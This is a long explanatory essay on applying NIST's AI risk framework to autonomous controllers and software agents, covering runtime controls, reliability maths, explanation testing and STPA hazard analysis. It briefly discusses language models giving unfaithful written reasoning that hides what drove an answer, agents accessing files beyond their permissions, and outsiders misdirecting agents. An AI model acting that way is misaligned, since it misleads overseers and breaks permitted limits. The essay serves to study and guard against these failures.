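# Trustworthiness Characteristics and Runtime Risk Controls for Autonomous Systems

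## What the risk frameworks ask of an autonomous system

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include industrial controllers, driverless trains and AI programs that operate other software. Organisations that build, buy or run such systems have to decide how much risk they can accept and what to do about the rest, and public bodies have written frameworks to help them. The main US framework is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce. The framework describes a trustworthy AI system by seven properties, or pairs of properties, called trustworthiness characteristics, one of which is safety. Maintaining these properties while the system operates requires runtime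 controls, which observe or limit what it does, such as an alarm on a strange sensor reading, a cap on how far a valve may move, or a switch back to manual control.

### From process controllers to software agents

Process controllers are the older kind of autonomous system. A controller reads a sensor, compares the reading with a target and moves a valve, heater or motor to close the gap, often repeating this several times a second. A household thermostat follows one fixed rule, while an AI controller uses a model that engineers have fitted to data, and can combine dozens of readings to arrive at settings that no engineer wrote down. Industrial controllers of both sorts belong to operational technology, the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical processes and equipment, such as pumps, breakers and signals. Mistakes in these systems have physical results, such as a burnt-out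 motor, that cannot be undone by restoring a backup.

A software agent is an autonomous system, usually built on a language model, that acts through software tools to do things such as search files, run code, send messages and place orders. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gives an official US definition of an agent as a system that can interact with an environment, receive information and carry out actions on its own "in service of a specified goal". An agent typically consists of at least one generative model (a model that produces text, code or other content) and scaffolding, the surrounding software that gives the model its tools. Larger systems contain several sub-agents and more software to coordinate them. The title uses "super intelligence"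 instead of "AI" because an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to use the new term for whatever US law already defines as AI, as Stanciuc reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

Whether a system counts as autonomous depends on how people connect it. A model has an advisory role if it proposes a valve setting to an operator, who decides whether to apply it. If the model's output controls the valve directly, the model becomes part of an autonomous system, with no change to its code. NIST's definition of an AI system covers both arrangements. It describes an engineered or machine-based system that generates predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of objectives, with "varying levels of autonomy". Controllers and agents can also operate in the same plant, where an agent that can send email can also open a breaker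 if it has access to the control software.

### Why testing before release is not enough

Tests before release catch many faults, but they cover only a small sample of the situations a system will meet. If a controller has ten sensors and each sensor's range is divided into just ten bands, there are 10^10 possible combinations of readings. A simulator that checked a thousand combinations every second would finish in about 116 days, which is slow but possible. But the right action often depends on the previous reading as well as the present one. Pairs of successive readings have 10^20 combinations, which would take about three billion years to check. Many of these never occur in a real plant, and engineers use that fact to choose their tests well. However, the dangerous combinations, such as a failed sensor during a storm, are often also rare in the records engineers use to choose tests.

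A controller also changes the data that reaches it. The records usually date from when an older controller or a human operator ran the plant. The new controller acts differently, so the plant moves into states that the old records barely contain, and readings from those states become the controller's next inputs.

Much of the difficulty with software agents comes from the length of their tasks. Suppose an agent takes the right step 99% of the time in tests of single steps. If the errors are independent, its chance of completing a 100-step task without an error is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Real errors are not independent, and agents correct some of their own, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. Still, an operator can infer little about a long unattended run from a score on short tests. An agent that reads web pages and emails also takes in text written by strangers. Some of them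 want to misdirect it, and once it is released they can use the finished product to work out how.

NIST warns that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those that emerge in real use. The data behind a system can change, sometimes suddenly, and some latent risks grow as the system adapts. Developers often do not know how customers will use a system, and customers may not recognise that their use carries risks the developer never considered. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the part of the framework that sets out what organisations should do, therefore calls for testing AI systems before deployment and regularly during operation.

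### The NIST framework

Congress called for the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST drafted it through a formal request for information, three workshops and public comment on a concept paper and two drafts, and released it on 26 January 2023, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* web page. Unlike the European Union's AI Act, which is law, the framework is voluntary. It applies across sectors, so a hospital, a bank and a railway can use the same text.

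NIST defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences, which can be good or bad. For bad consequences, it calls risk "a function of" the harm and its likelihood, without specifying the function. Engineers often multiply the two. Suppose one fault stops a pump once a month and costs $1,000 each time, while another wrecks the pump hall once a century and costs $1.2 million. Multiplication gives $12,000 a year for both, yet few owners would treat them alike. If the second fault could also kill someone, NIST would give it higher priority, since it reserves the most urgent priority and the most thorough risk management process for risks of serious injury or death.

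NIST leaves others to decide how much risk is acceptable. Risk tolerance, an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives, varies with the law, the sector and the use. NIST says organisations should follow their sector's rules where these exist and define a reasonable tolerance themselves where they don't. It concedes that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable in some contexts, where nobody has worked out how to set a tolerance. But if severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, NIST says organisations should stop development and deployment safely until they can manage the risk.

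Four of the seven trustworthiness characteristics that NIST lists are pairs: valid and reliable, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable. The other three are safe, privacy-enhanced, and fair, with harmful bias managed. All seven are qualities that an organisation is trying to secure. The activities for securing them fall into four groups, which NIST calls functions:

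- **Govern** covers policies, roles, training and culture, and runs through the other functions.
- **Map** establishes the context: what the system is for, where it will work, whom it could harm. It should leave the organisation able to make a first decision on whether to go ahead at all.
- **Measure** covers tests, metrics and monitoring.
- **Manage** covers what the organisation then does about the risks, including response and recovery.

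The functions divide into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes, in a sentence or short paragraph, an outcome for the organisation to achieve.

### The functions as runtime work

Much of the framework concerns policy, documentation and consultation. The subcategories below apply most directly to a system that is already running. The second column condenses NIST's text, and the last two restate it in engineering terms that are not NIST's own. In the table, a fallback is the simpler controller, manual procedure or safe state that takes over when the main system is no longer allowed to act.

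| Subcategory | Outcome in the framework | Work during operation | Left for the organisation to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern 3.2 | Policies that define and separate roles in human-AI work and oversight | Name who watches the system on each shift and who may overrule it | How many systems one person can supervise |
| Map 2.2 | Documentation of the system's knowledge limits and of how people may use and oversee its output | Check live inputs against those limits | Where the limits lie |
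| Map 3.3 | A specified and documented scope of application | Refuse or hand over tasks outside the scope | How to recognise such a task |
| Map 3.5 | Defined, assessed and documented processes for human oversight | Give the overseer a display, an alarm and a working means of intervention | Which actions need approval in advance |
| Measure 2.4 | Monitoring of the behaviour of the system and its components in production | Record and check inputs, outputs and actions | What to record, how often, and what counts as abnormal |
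| Measure 2.6 | Regular safety evaluation; residual risk within tolerance; an ability to fail safely; metrics that reflect real-time monitoring and response times | Exercise the fallback and time the response | The longest acceptable delay, and which state is safe |
| Measure 3.1 | Regular tracking of known, unanticipated and emergent risks | Compare actual with intended performance | How large a drift calls for action |
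| Manage 2.3 | Procedures for response and recovery when a previously unknown risk appears | Keep a cautious response ready for alarms that nobody can explain | When to stop first and investigate afterwards |
| Manage 2.4 | Mechanisms and clear responsibilities to supersede, disengage or deactivate a system that departs from its intended use | Build and rehearse override, disconnection and shutdown | Who or what acts, and at which reading |
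| Manage 4.1 | Monitoring plans after deployment, including user input, override, incident response, recovery and change management | Collect reports and check updates before they go live | Which changes need fresh approval |

Several of these provisions depend on one another, including Manage 2.4 and Measure 2.6. Manage 2.4 refers to superseding, disengaging and deactivating a system. NIST does not define these verbs, but an engineer would read them as three different actions. Superseding a system lets another command take precedence while the system keeps running. Disengaging it cuts its connection to the process, though it may go on computing. Deactivating it turns it off. Deactivation is usually harmless in an office program, but it may not be in a plant. If the system was running a cooling pump, the heat is still there after the system is switched off. An organisation that reads Manage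 2.4 alone could install a stop button and assume it had done enough. Measure 2.6 adds that the system must be able to fail safely, particularly when pushed beyond its knowledge limits. For many physical processes, that means a fallback has to be ready before anyone presses the button.

### Outcomes without mechanisms or thresholds

Every entry in the table describes a result, and none specifies a type of monitor, a maximum delay, a tolerable failure rate or a design for the override. NIST left these out deliberately because it wants human judgement to settle the metrics for each trustworthiness characteristic and "the precise threshold values". It also notes a lack of consensus on robust ways to measure risk and trustworthiness.

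A general framework could hardly set a single response time under Measure 2.6, because systems differ in how quickly they can cause harm. A tank with 20 cubic metres of free space, filling 2 cubic metres a minute faster than it drains, overflows in ten minutes, so an operator who reliably closes the inlet within five has time to spare. A software agent with the wrong permissions can delete a database in a second, so the only useful control is one that acts before the deletion. A response time short enough for the agent would be needlessly strict for the tank.

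The subcategories constrain an organisation somewhat when applied together. Under Map 1.5, an organisation determines and documents its risk tolerance, and under Measure 2.6 it demonstrates that the remaining risk does not exceed that tolerance. But the organisation chooses the tolerance and whether to adopt both subcategories. NIST states that the actions are not a checklist and that some organisations may select only some of them. Under Measure 1.1, an organisation may also leave a risk or a trustworthiness characteristic unmeasured if it documents the omission properly.

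As a result, knowing that an operator follows the NIST framework is very little help in predicting what a particular system will do when a sensor fails. Two operators could both report that they have met Manage 2.4, one with an automatic cut-off that it tests every month and the other with a telephone number on the control room wall and a named engineer who answers it. Each can point to a mechanism and a responsible person, so a customer or inspector who wants to know which plant is safer will need evidence other than the framework report. NIST cautions that using the framework alone will not create the right accountability or incentives. In 2023 it also left to future work whether the framework makes AI systems measurably more trustworthy.

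The framework's online companion, the Playbook, suggests actions for the subcategories and is also voluntary. Profiles adapt the framework to one sector or kind of technology. NIST issued a profile for generative AI on 26 July 2024 and released a concept note for a critical infrastructure profile on 7 April 2026.

### The framework in December 2026

Version 1.0 is still current. NIST meant it to be a "living document", with a formal review no later than 2028, and is already revising it. Part of its brief comes from the White House AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, which told NIST to eliminate references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to a notice on the web edition of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). No draft appears on the framework's page or on the page of NIST's AI programme, which NIST updated on 30 September 2026.

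That instruction barely affects the runtime subcategories, since the entries on monitoring, safe failure and deactivation mention none of the three topics. Govern 3.2, on oversight roles, is more likely to be affected because its category heading concerns workforce diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST may have to move or renumber it. Adding "version 1.0" to any subcategory number cited in a contract or safety argument would keep the reference clear if the numbering changes.

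NIST has meanwhile issued two drafts on related subjects, separate from the revised framework. One is the TEVV-Athlon Framework (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation), which was open for comment until 6 October 2026. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (American National Standards Institute, 2026) describes a four-stage method for organisations to build their own evaluations instead of using one-size-fits-all tests. The other draft, which NIST (2026) released on 9 November, classifies attacks on AI systems, including software agents, and the measures against them. It is open for comment until 18 December.

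## Turning trustworthiness characteristics into testable requirements

A requirement is testable if two competent people would agree, from the same evidence, whether a system meets it. "The controller shall be reliable" is not testable, because one person may take it to mean a day without faults and the other a year. The seven trustworthiness characteristics in the NIST framework are similarly broad aims, and somebody has to turn them into statements that an engineer can check. NIST's definitions of the characteristics are a better starting point for this than their names.

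### Definitions that depend on conditions

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the framework chapter on the seven characteristics, takes most of its engineering definitions from two International Organization for Standardization (ISO) vocabularies, ISO 9000:2015 on quality management and ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022 on trustworthiness.

NIST treats "valid and reliable" as the base for the other characteristics. Validation, in the ISO 9000 definition, means confirming with objective evidence that a system meets the requirements for a specific intended use. A model that predicts pump failures well in one factory has not yet been validated for a factory with different pumps. TS 5723 defines the other three terms in this group. Reliability is the ability to "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". Accuracy is the closeness of results to the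 true values, or to values accepted as true. Robustness is the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, and NIST adds that a robust system should also limit harm to people in unexpected settings.

Accuracy is the easiest of these characteristics to measure badly. If a pump fails on one day in a hundred, a model that always predicts "no failure" is right 99% of the time and misses every failure. NIST therefore asks for false positive and false negative rates, and for test data that represent the expected conditions of use. It also notes that accuracy and robustness can conflict. For example, a model fitted closely to records of ordinary days may be very accurate on such days but perform poorly during a flood.

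TS 5723 defines a safe system as one that does not, "under defined conditions", lead to a state that endangers life, health, property or the environment. The definitions of safety and reliability both leave the conditions open, so whoever writes the requirement has to specify them. If a lift has carried eight people for ten years without a fault, that record doesn't show how it would behave with twelve.

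Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim for an AI system needs a definition of failure, an operating envelope and evidence. The operating envelope is the conditions and limits within which tests or experience have shown that the system works acceptably. They say the definition of failure should cover unacceptable methods as well as wrong results, so it would count as a failure if a software agent finished its task by opening a file it had no permission to read.

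Reliability and safety are separate claims. A metal press that always closes on time is reliable, but it is dangerous if it also closes on a hand. A train that halts at every doubtful signal may be safe but useless. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey about robots and other AI systems with physical bodies, proposes a measure that combines the two. This safe-success rate is the share of trials in which the system completes the task without an unacceptable violation. Suppose a robot completes 90 of 100 trials, but commits an unacceptable violation in 6 of those 90 and in 3 of the 10 it fails. Its completion rate is 90%, its safe-success rate is 84%, and 9% of its trials are unsafe. A robot that refused every task would have no unsafe trials, but its safe-success rate would be zero.

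### From an aim to a requirement

A testable version of "the level controller shall be reliable" has to name the conditions, the measure, the threshold and the period. For a controller that keeps a storage tank from running dry or overflowing, it might read:

> When inflow is below 400 cubic metres an hour and all level sensors are working, the controller keeps the tank level between 2.0 and 3.5 metres in at least 99.9% of one-minute readings in each 30-day period, and the level never stays outside that range for longer than five minutes.

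Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so the 99.9% threshold alone would allow 43 minutes outside the limits. Those minutes could all come in one stretch, long enough for the tank to overflow, so the requirement also limits how long an excursion can last.

The conditions need as much care as the threshold. This requirement does not apply when a level sensor has failed, so the controller needs a second requirement for that case, perhaps that it hand over to an operator within 30 seconds. The operator should also report how many hours fell outside the stated conditions. Otherwise a plant could meet its target every month by classing its worst hours as exceptional. If staff or software check a condition while the system runs, Yang and colleagues say the requirement should also state the response, its deadline, and who has the authority to resolve the issue.

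Buyers can also present written requirements of this kind to their suppliers. NIST intends its planned critical infrastructure profile to help operators communicate their trustworthiness requirements "in an actionable way" to developers and others in the supply chain.

Testers usually report the share of tasks that a software agent completes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) proposes twelve further measures, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. To measure consistency of outcome, testers run each task several times and average (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the success rate for each task. An agent that succeeds on half of its runs at every task scores 0, while one that always succeeds at half the tasks and always fails at the others scores 1. Both agents complete 50% of their runs, but users of the second can learn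 which tasks it fails and assign them to somebody else.

The robustness measures are ratios. If an agent completes 80% of tasks normally and 60% when testers make its tools time out, its robustness to faults is 0.75. Predictability concerns the agent's stated confidence. The agent should complete about 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence.

Rabanser and colleagues applied these measures to 15 models on two benchmarks. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose but reliability improved only a little. Developers have since released more capable models, so the scores are dated. Reliability is still worth measuring separately, because an average success rate cannot distinguish the two agents above.

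### How many hours show that a system is reliable

Reliability engineers often begin by assuming a constant failure rate, written λ and measured in failures per hour. The probability that a system runs for t hours without failing is then

R(t) = exp(−λt)

A system with a failure rate (λ) of 1 per 10,000 hours has a 99% chance of running for 100 hours without failure, a 90% chance for 1,000 hours and a 42% chance for a year of continuous operation. Although the rate looks small, most units will fail at least once in their first year.

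Suppose an engineer wants to show that the true rate is lower than this. If λ were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no failure in T hours would be exp(−T/10,000). The engineer needs a test long enough to bring that chance down to 5%:

T = −ln(0.05) × 10,000 ≈ 3.0 × 10,000 = 30,000 hours

That is about 3.4 years for one unit. If the unit runs that long without a failure, the engineer can state with 95% confidence that λ is below 1 in 10,000 hours. The 95% refers to the test procedure, which a system with a failure rate at or above that limit would pass at most one time in twenty. A test that allows one failure needs about 47,400 hours.

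Ten units running in parallel would need only 125 days each if their failures were independent. Failures are unlikely to be independent among ten copies of one model in the same district, because the copies share faults and are exposed to the same storms. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together.

The method is impractical for very rare failures. Rabanser and colleagues give the US aviation regulator's target as one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate would take about 342,000 years of flying with one aircraft, or 342 years with a thousand. Evidence that a system meets such a target must therefore come largely from design and analysis, which is one reason standards for safety equipment set integrity levels that govern how engineers build it.

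As Pan and colleagues point out, exposure for an AI system may be measured in miles, hours of task time or calls to software tools, so hours are not always the right unit. If an agent handles separate tasks, completing about 3,000 in a row without a failure would show, again with 95% confidence, that it fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000. A test bench might run that many in a day, but the results are useful evidence only if the test tasks resemble those the agent will face at work.

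A model update can invalidate the calculation. Pan and colleagues want measured results for the exact configuration in use, because evidence from an earlier model, prompt, tool or workflow may no longer be valid. If an operator updates a controller every three months, a single unit runs each version for about 2,190 hours. If no failures occur in that time, the results support a failure rate below 1 in 730 hours, well short of the target. Reaching 30,000 hours before the next update would take 14 units.

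An engineer might reasonably argue that some of the old hours still count if, for example, the new version gives the same outputs on a year of recorded inputs. Yang and colleagues accept targeted retesting for minor changes. But there is no agreed formula for how many hours still count after an update, so the engineer should record how much they discounted the old hours and why.

The result can also fail with the software untouched:

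- The failure rate may not be constant. Sensors wear and drift, and a spring test includes no frost.
- The conditions may change. Yang and colleagues list recalibrated sensors, altered networks, new users and new tasks among the changes that can end a claim.
- Staff may miss failures, or prevent them by stepping in. If operators quietly corrected the controller 40 times, the 30,000 hours describe the controller and its operators together.

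### Testing explanations

NIST distinguishes three characteristics that people often confuse. Transparency can show what happened in a system, explainability can show how the system reached a decision, and interpretability can show why it reached that decision and what the decision means to the user.

Suppose a controller stops a pump. For transparency, the operator needs a log of the sensor readings, software version, command and time. An explanation of the mechanism would be that the bearing temperature contributed most to the model's output. The interpretation would be that the bearing was probably about to seize and the controller stopped the pump to protect it. An operator can have a complete log without knowing why the pump stopped, or see a convincing reason on the screen that is unrelated to how the model reached its output.

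An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the output. Operators can find a false explanation as convincing as a true one, so changing the inputs is a better test than asking operators. Testers take recorded cases in which the explanation attributed a stop command to a hot bearing, change only the bearing temperature to its normal value, and run the model again offline. If the explanation is faithful, the stop command should disappear in most cases. In the same recorded cases, testers then change an input that the explanation left out, such as the time of day. If that also removes the command, the explanation omitted a cause.

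These tests have weaknesses. A normal bearing temperature next to violent vibration may be a combination that never occurs, and the model's response to it may be meaningless. Two causes may also each be enough to stop the pump, so that removing one changes nothing even though the explanation was true. A requirement should leave room for such cases. "The controller's decisions shall be explainable" could become:

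> For every automatic pump stop that occurs while all sensors are working, the controller must record its inputs, software version, command and stated cause within one second. Each month, testers re-run the model on 100 randomly chosen stops with the stated cause set to its normal value. In at least 90 of these runs, the model must no longer issue the stop command.

Language models produce a different kind of explanation, a written chain of reasoning. Pan and colleagues warn that this reasoning can be unsound, rest on invented premises or misdescribe the process behind the answer, even when the answer is right. Testers can add a hint to the question that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer and its reasoning never mentions the hint, the reasoning is unfaithful. Testers can also alter a step in the reasoning and let the model continue from there. If the answer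 stays the same whichever step they alter, it probably did not depend on the written reasoning.

Pan and colleagues count a correct answer after invalid reasoning as a failure. This rule makes more sense where a supervisor approves actions after reading the reasoning, because the supervisor is then approving something other than what the system is doing. It seems harsh for a controller judged by the level in a tank, where a bad reason for a good valve setting does no immediate damage. Pan and colleagues also count recognising a gap in the reasoning and referring the case to a person as a success. That rule needs a limit on referrals, or a system could score perfectly by referring every case.

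### Security, accountability, privacy and fairness

NIST calls a system secure if it maintains confidentiality, integrity and availability through protection mechanisms that prevent unauthorised access and use. Under its definition of resilience, adapted from TS 5723, a system can withstand unexpected adverse events or changes, or degrade safely when necessary. A security requirement has to name an attacker as well as operating conditions. NIST's November 2026 draft on attacks helps because it sorts them by the stage of the system's life and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For example, a requirement could cover an outsider who can email an agent but has no password. Hours of operation without failure are weak evidence that a system meets such a requirement, because an attacker looks for inputs that the tests missed.

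NIST cites no ISO definition for accountability, privacy or fairness, so the writer of a requirement has more to define. NIST says that accountability presupposes transparency. A requirement might name who answers for the system and how soon the operator must learn of a harmful output. Privacy covers freedom from intrusion, limits on observation and people's control over information about themselves. Testers can check part of privacy by trying to infer from a model's outputs whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

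Fairness is harder to turn into a testable requirement because people disagree about what it requires. NIST distinguishes systemic bias, computational and statistical bias, and human-cognitive bias, and says that each can occur without prejudice or intent to discriminate. It also warns that a system with balanced predictions across groups may still be inaccessible to people with disabilities. NIST currently says that fairness includes concerns for "equality and equity", but it may change that wording in the revision now under way. Such a change would not affect a contract that states its own measure, such as the largest acceptable gap in error rates between two groups.

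### When each characteristic can be checked

Some properties can be checked while a system runs, others only in samples that staff examine later, and others only by judgement before release. Most of the seven characteristics include properties from more than one of these stages, as the table shows. The sorting is an engineering interpretation and does not come from NIST.

| Characteristic | During operation | Afterwards, from samples | Before release |
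|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Failures, uptime, inputs outside the operating envelope | Accuracy, once the true value is known | Fitness for the intended use; behaviour in rare conditions |
| Safe | Breaches of physical limits; response times | Near misses | Behaviour in emergencies too dangerous to stage |
| Secure and resilient | Access attempts; recovery time | Traces of an intrusion | Resistance to skilled attackers |
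| Accountable and transparent | Whether log entries arrive | Whether the logs are complete and the right people heard | Who is responsible for what |
| Explainable and interpretable | Whether an explanation is present | Whether it is faithful | Whether operators understand it |
| Privacy-enhanced | Personal data leaving the system | Whether staff deleted data on time | What outsiders could infer about people in the training data |
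| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Very little | Error rates by group | Choice of fairness measure; access for disabled people |

Runtime controls can respond directly only to what is in the second column. Accuracy mostly falls outside it because the actual outcome is known only later. If a model predicts that a bearing will fail within 30 days, nobody can mark that prediction wrong until the 30 days are over. Until then, the plant has to rely on substitutes, such as whether today's readings resemble the training data. The worst failures mostly belong in the last column, and an operator who waits to observe them will respond too late.

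### Measuring, combining and trading the characteristics

Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025) object in *CORTEX* that the NIST framework is descriptive and gives organisations no method for quantifying risk, whether to rank problems or to compare systems. NIST accepts that agreed methods are lacking, and warns in *Framing Risk* (2023) that measures can be oversimplified, be gamed or miss differences between affected groups. Rabanser and colleagues' measures partly fill this gap for software agents. CORTEX (Composite Overlay for Risk Tiering and Exposure) attempts to solve the separate problem of combining the results.

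Muhammad and colleagues sorted more than 1,200 incidents from a public database into 29 groups of vulnerabilities, such as leaks of personal data. Each group receives a likelihood L and an impact I on scales that run up to 5. The method scales their product to lie between 0 and 1 and converts it into a severity U = 1 − exp(−k × L × I), with k set to 3 in the worked examples. Severity then enters a weighted sum:

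Score = 0.35U + 0.15C + 0.15G + 0.10T + 0.10E + 0.15R

C is the sensitivity of the context, G is the level of governance, T is technical exposure, E is exposure to the public and other jurisdictions, and R is the risk that remains after safeguards. Each lies between 0 and 1. A score of 0.85 or more is "critical", and a score below 0.30 is "minimal".

For a public chatbot, Muhammad and colleagues set the five modifiers at 0.70, 0.75, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.60, which together contribute 0.438 to every vulnerability's score. Scores therefore range from 0.438, when likelihood is zero, to 0.770, when likelihood and impact are both at their highest. No vulnerability in this chatbot can be rated critical or minimal. Because the modifiers are the same for all 29 groups, the ranking depends only on likelihood times impact.

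The weighted sum also lets unrelated changes cancel out. If an operator removed logging and fallbacks and R rose from 0.4 to 0.7, the score would rise by 0.045. Moving the system to a market with lighter regulation, so that G fell from 0.95 to 0.65, would lower the score by the same amount, returning it to its original value even though the system had lost its safeguards. The treatment of R is also inconsistent. Under the formula, cutting R from 0.60 to 0.55 lowers the score by 0.0075, but in discussing their simulations Muhammad and colleagues treat the lower R as a sign of weaker controls and report a rise in the score of 0.02 to 0.03.

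They acknowledge that incident databases miss many events, that impact scores rely on expert judgement, and that a single number for R is a narrow way to represent safeguards. Organisations can also choose their own weights. A corrected version might help a large organisation decide which of several hundred problems to look at first. NIST favours combining risks for similar purposes. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announced a draft guide to aggregating and normalising technology risks, including those from AI, so that executives can weigh them against other risks when they allocate resources.

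A workable way to decide whether a system is acceptable is to require it to pass a separate threshold for each characteristic that matters to its use. This is one reading of NIST's position that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", which means that good privacy cannot make up for poor safety. A literal reading would be less workable because it would require a common scale for comparing the two. NIST also says that the characteristics rarely all apply in every setting. A drainage pump that handles no personal data, for example, has no meaningful privacy score to compare. Yang and colleagues use a similar rule in their six levels of trustworthiness for robots, which limit a system to the level of its least well supported safety-critical dimension.

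Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, predictability and robustness, but they keep safety out of the average and treat any deterioration in it as a violation of a hard constraint. Their safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its expected severity. An agent that does the most severe kind of harm in 1% of its tasks would therefore score 0.99. If its other three scores were 0.80, including safety would raise the average from 0.80 to about 0.85 despite that harm. Even when reported separately, a score of 0.99 looks reassuring, so a requirement is better expressed as a limit on severe violations. Designers apply the same idea to single actions with a hard gate, a condition that an action must meet whatever its other scores are.

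No formula can decide how to trade one characteristic against another. NIST gives the examples of accuracy against interpretability and, when data are sparse, privacy against accuracy. Suppose a plant has 500 failing bearings a year. A model made of twelve readable rules misses 4% of them, and a neural network that nobody can read misses 2%, so the network catches ten more. If each missed bearing costs $5,000, choosing the readable rules costs an extra $50,000 a year. Some managers would pay that to be able to check the model's logic, but few would if a seized bearing could injure someone. NIST says that such analyses can reveal a trade-off and its size, but that the choice depends on the values at stake and should be transparent and justifiable.

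NIST leaves thresholds open because how much risk is acceptable depends on the context. That is a good reason not to set one universal number, but a weaker reason to let an organisation claim that a system has a characteristic without giving any number. NIST could ask organisations to state the conditions, measure, threshold and period behind every such claim, and still let them or their regulators set the values.

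## Finding the hazards and setting the limits of operation

A testable requirement states the conditions in which it applies, so an engineer first has to find out which conditions matter. In the NIST framework, this work belongs to the Map function. Under Map 1.1, an organisation documents a system's purpose, users, intended settings and underlying assumptions. Under Map 5.1, it documents the likelihood and magnitude of "each identified impact", using sources such as past uses, public incident reports and outside feedback. NIST does not prescribe a method for identifying the impacts, and incident reports cover only hazards that someone has already encountered.

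Safety engineers have several methods for finding hazards and setting limits of operation. The engineer describes the system and its surroundings, lists what people could lose, traces how each loss could happen, and derives limits that prevent it.

### How STPA works

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is one such method, and engineers use it widely in aviation and for autonomous vehicles. It treats safety as a matter of control: accidents happen when the people and machines in charge of a process fail to keep it within safe limits. The standard guide is by Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*. An analysis goes through five steps:

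1. List the losses and the hazards. A loss is something people want to avoid, such as an injury. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. Ice on a road is not a hazard in this sense, because it belongs to the environment. A car that is closer to the vehicle ahead than its own stopping distance is in a hazardous state. Inverting the hazard gives a constraint: the car must stay at least its stopping distance behind.
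2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what sends commands to what, and what feedback comes back. It includes people as well as equipment.
3. Find the unsafe control actions. For each command, the analyst asks when it would be dangerous not to give it, to give it, to give it too early, too late or out of order, and to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. Work out why a controller might do each of these things. Often its process model, meaning its internal picture of the process, is wrong.
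5. Write constraints that prevent the unsafe actions or their causes.

STPA assumes the worst case and does not calculate probabilities. An organisation that wants the likelihoods in Map 5.1 has to estimate them separately.

### What a list of component failures misses

In older methods, such as failure modes and effects analysis, engineers take the parts of a system one at a time and ask how each could fail. This works well if the parts are largely independent and accidents begin with a breakage. Leveson and Thomas describe several accidents that began in other ways. The Mars Polar Lander had sensors on its legs to detect touchdown, so that software could shut down the descent engines. The sensors produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but nobody had put it in the software requirements. The software registered a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above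 the surface.

In STPA, the engineer starts from a command such as "shut down the engines", identifies that it is unsafe while the spacecraft is in the air, and asks what could cause the software to issue it then. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) traces an error of this kind to the software's process model, which showed the spacecraft as already on the ground. An engineer checking each part for faults would have missed this error because nothing was broken.

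Leveson and Thomas report that in many comparisons STPA found every accident scenario that older methods found, plus many more, at lower cost. They advocate the method, and some of the comparisons come from workshops devoted to it, so the claim needs independent support. The accidents are better evidence that components can interact dangerously even when none of them fails, although it is easier to identify a cause after an accident than before one.

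Some analysts now use language models to draft hazard analyses, which adds another system that can go wrong. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to one such tool. The hazards it identifies include the tool's governing rules changing between runs and a report going out by email with unresolved validation errors.

### An AI controller for chlorine

An imaginary US waterworks filters river water for about 80,000 people. A pump adds chlorine as the water enters a 500-cubic-metre contact tank. At the normal flow of 1,000 cubic metres an hour, the water spends 30 minutes in the tank. An analyser at the outlet measures the residual, the chlorine still in the water as it leaves for the pipe network.

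An AI controller reads the flow, temperature, cloudiness of the filtered water and chlorine residual every five minutes, then sets the chlorine dose. Engineers fitted its model to three years of plant records. The target residual is 0.8 milligrams per litre (mg/L). On an ordinary day the controller doses 2.0 mg/L, of which 1.2 mg/L (the chlorine demand) reacts with substances in the water.

The three most important losses are illness from microbes, harm to people from too much chlorine or its by-products, and loss of the town's water supply, including water for fighting fires. The matching hazards are water entering the network with too little chlorine, with too much chlorine, or not at all. Closing the outlet causes the third hazard, so it is not a safe response to every problem.

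Federal rules give a number for each of the first two. The Environmental Protection Agency's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations* sets a maximum residual of 4.0 mg/L and lists eye and nose irritation and stomach discomfort as effects of exceeding it over the long term. *§ 141.72 Disinfection*, in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations, sets a minimum of 0.2 mg/L for water entering the network, and the residual may not stay below that for more than four hours.

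Neither number is suitable as a limit for a controller. Compliance with the maximum depends on a running annual average of monthly averages, according to J. J. Keller's *§ 141.133 Compliance requirements*, a commercial copy of the regulation. A plant that averaged 1.0 mg/L for eleven months could average 37 mg/L in the twelfth without breaking this rule. Operators may also exceed 4.0 mg/L for as long as they need to deal with contamination, for example after a pipe break, under a provision reproduced in FindLaw's *§ 40.141.130 General requirements*. For the minimum, the four-hour allowance would let almost 4,000 cubic metres of water leave the plant with no chlorine in it, although a separate duty to remove or inactivate 99.9% of *Giardia* parasites and 99.99% of viruses might prevent that. The plant's engineers therefore choose a tighter range for the controller, from 0.5 to 2.0 mg/L at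 all times.

### Three unsafe control actions

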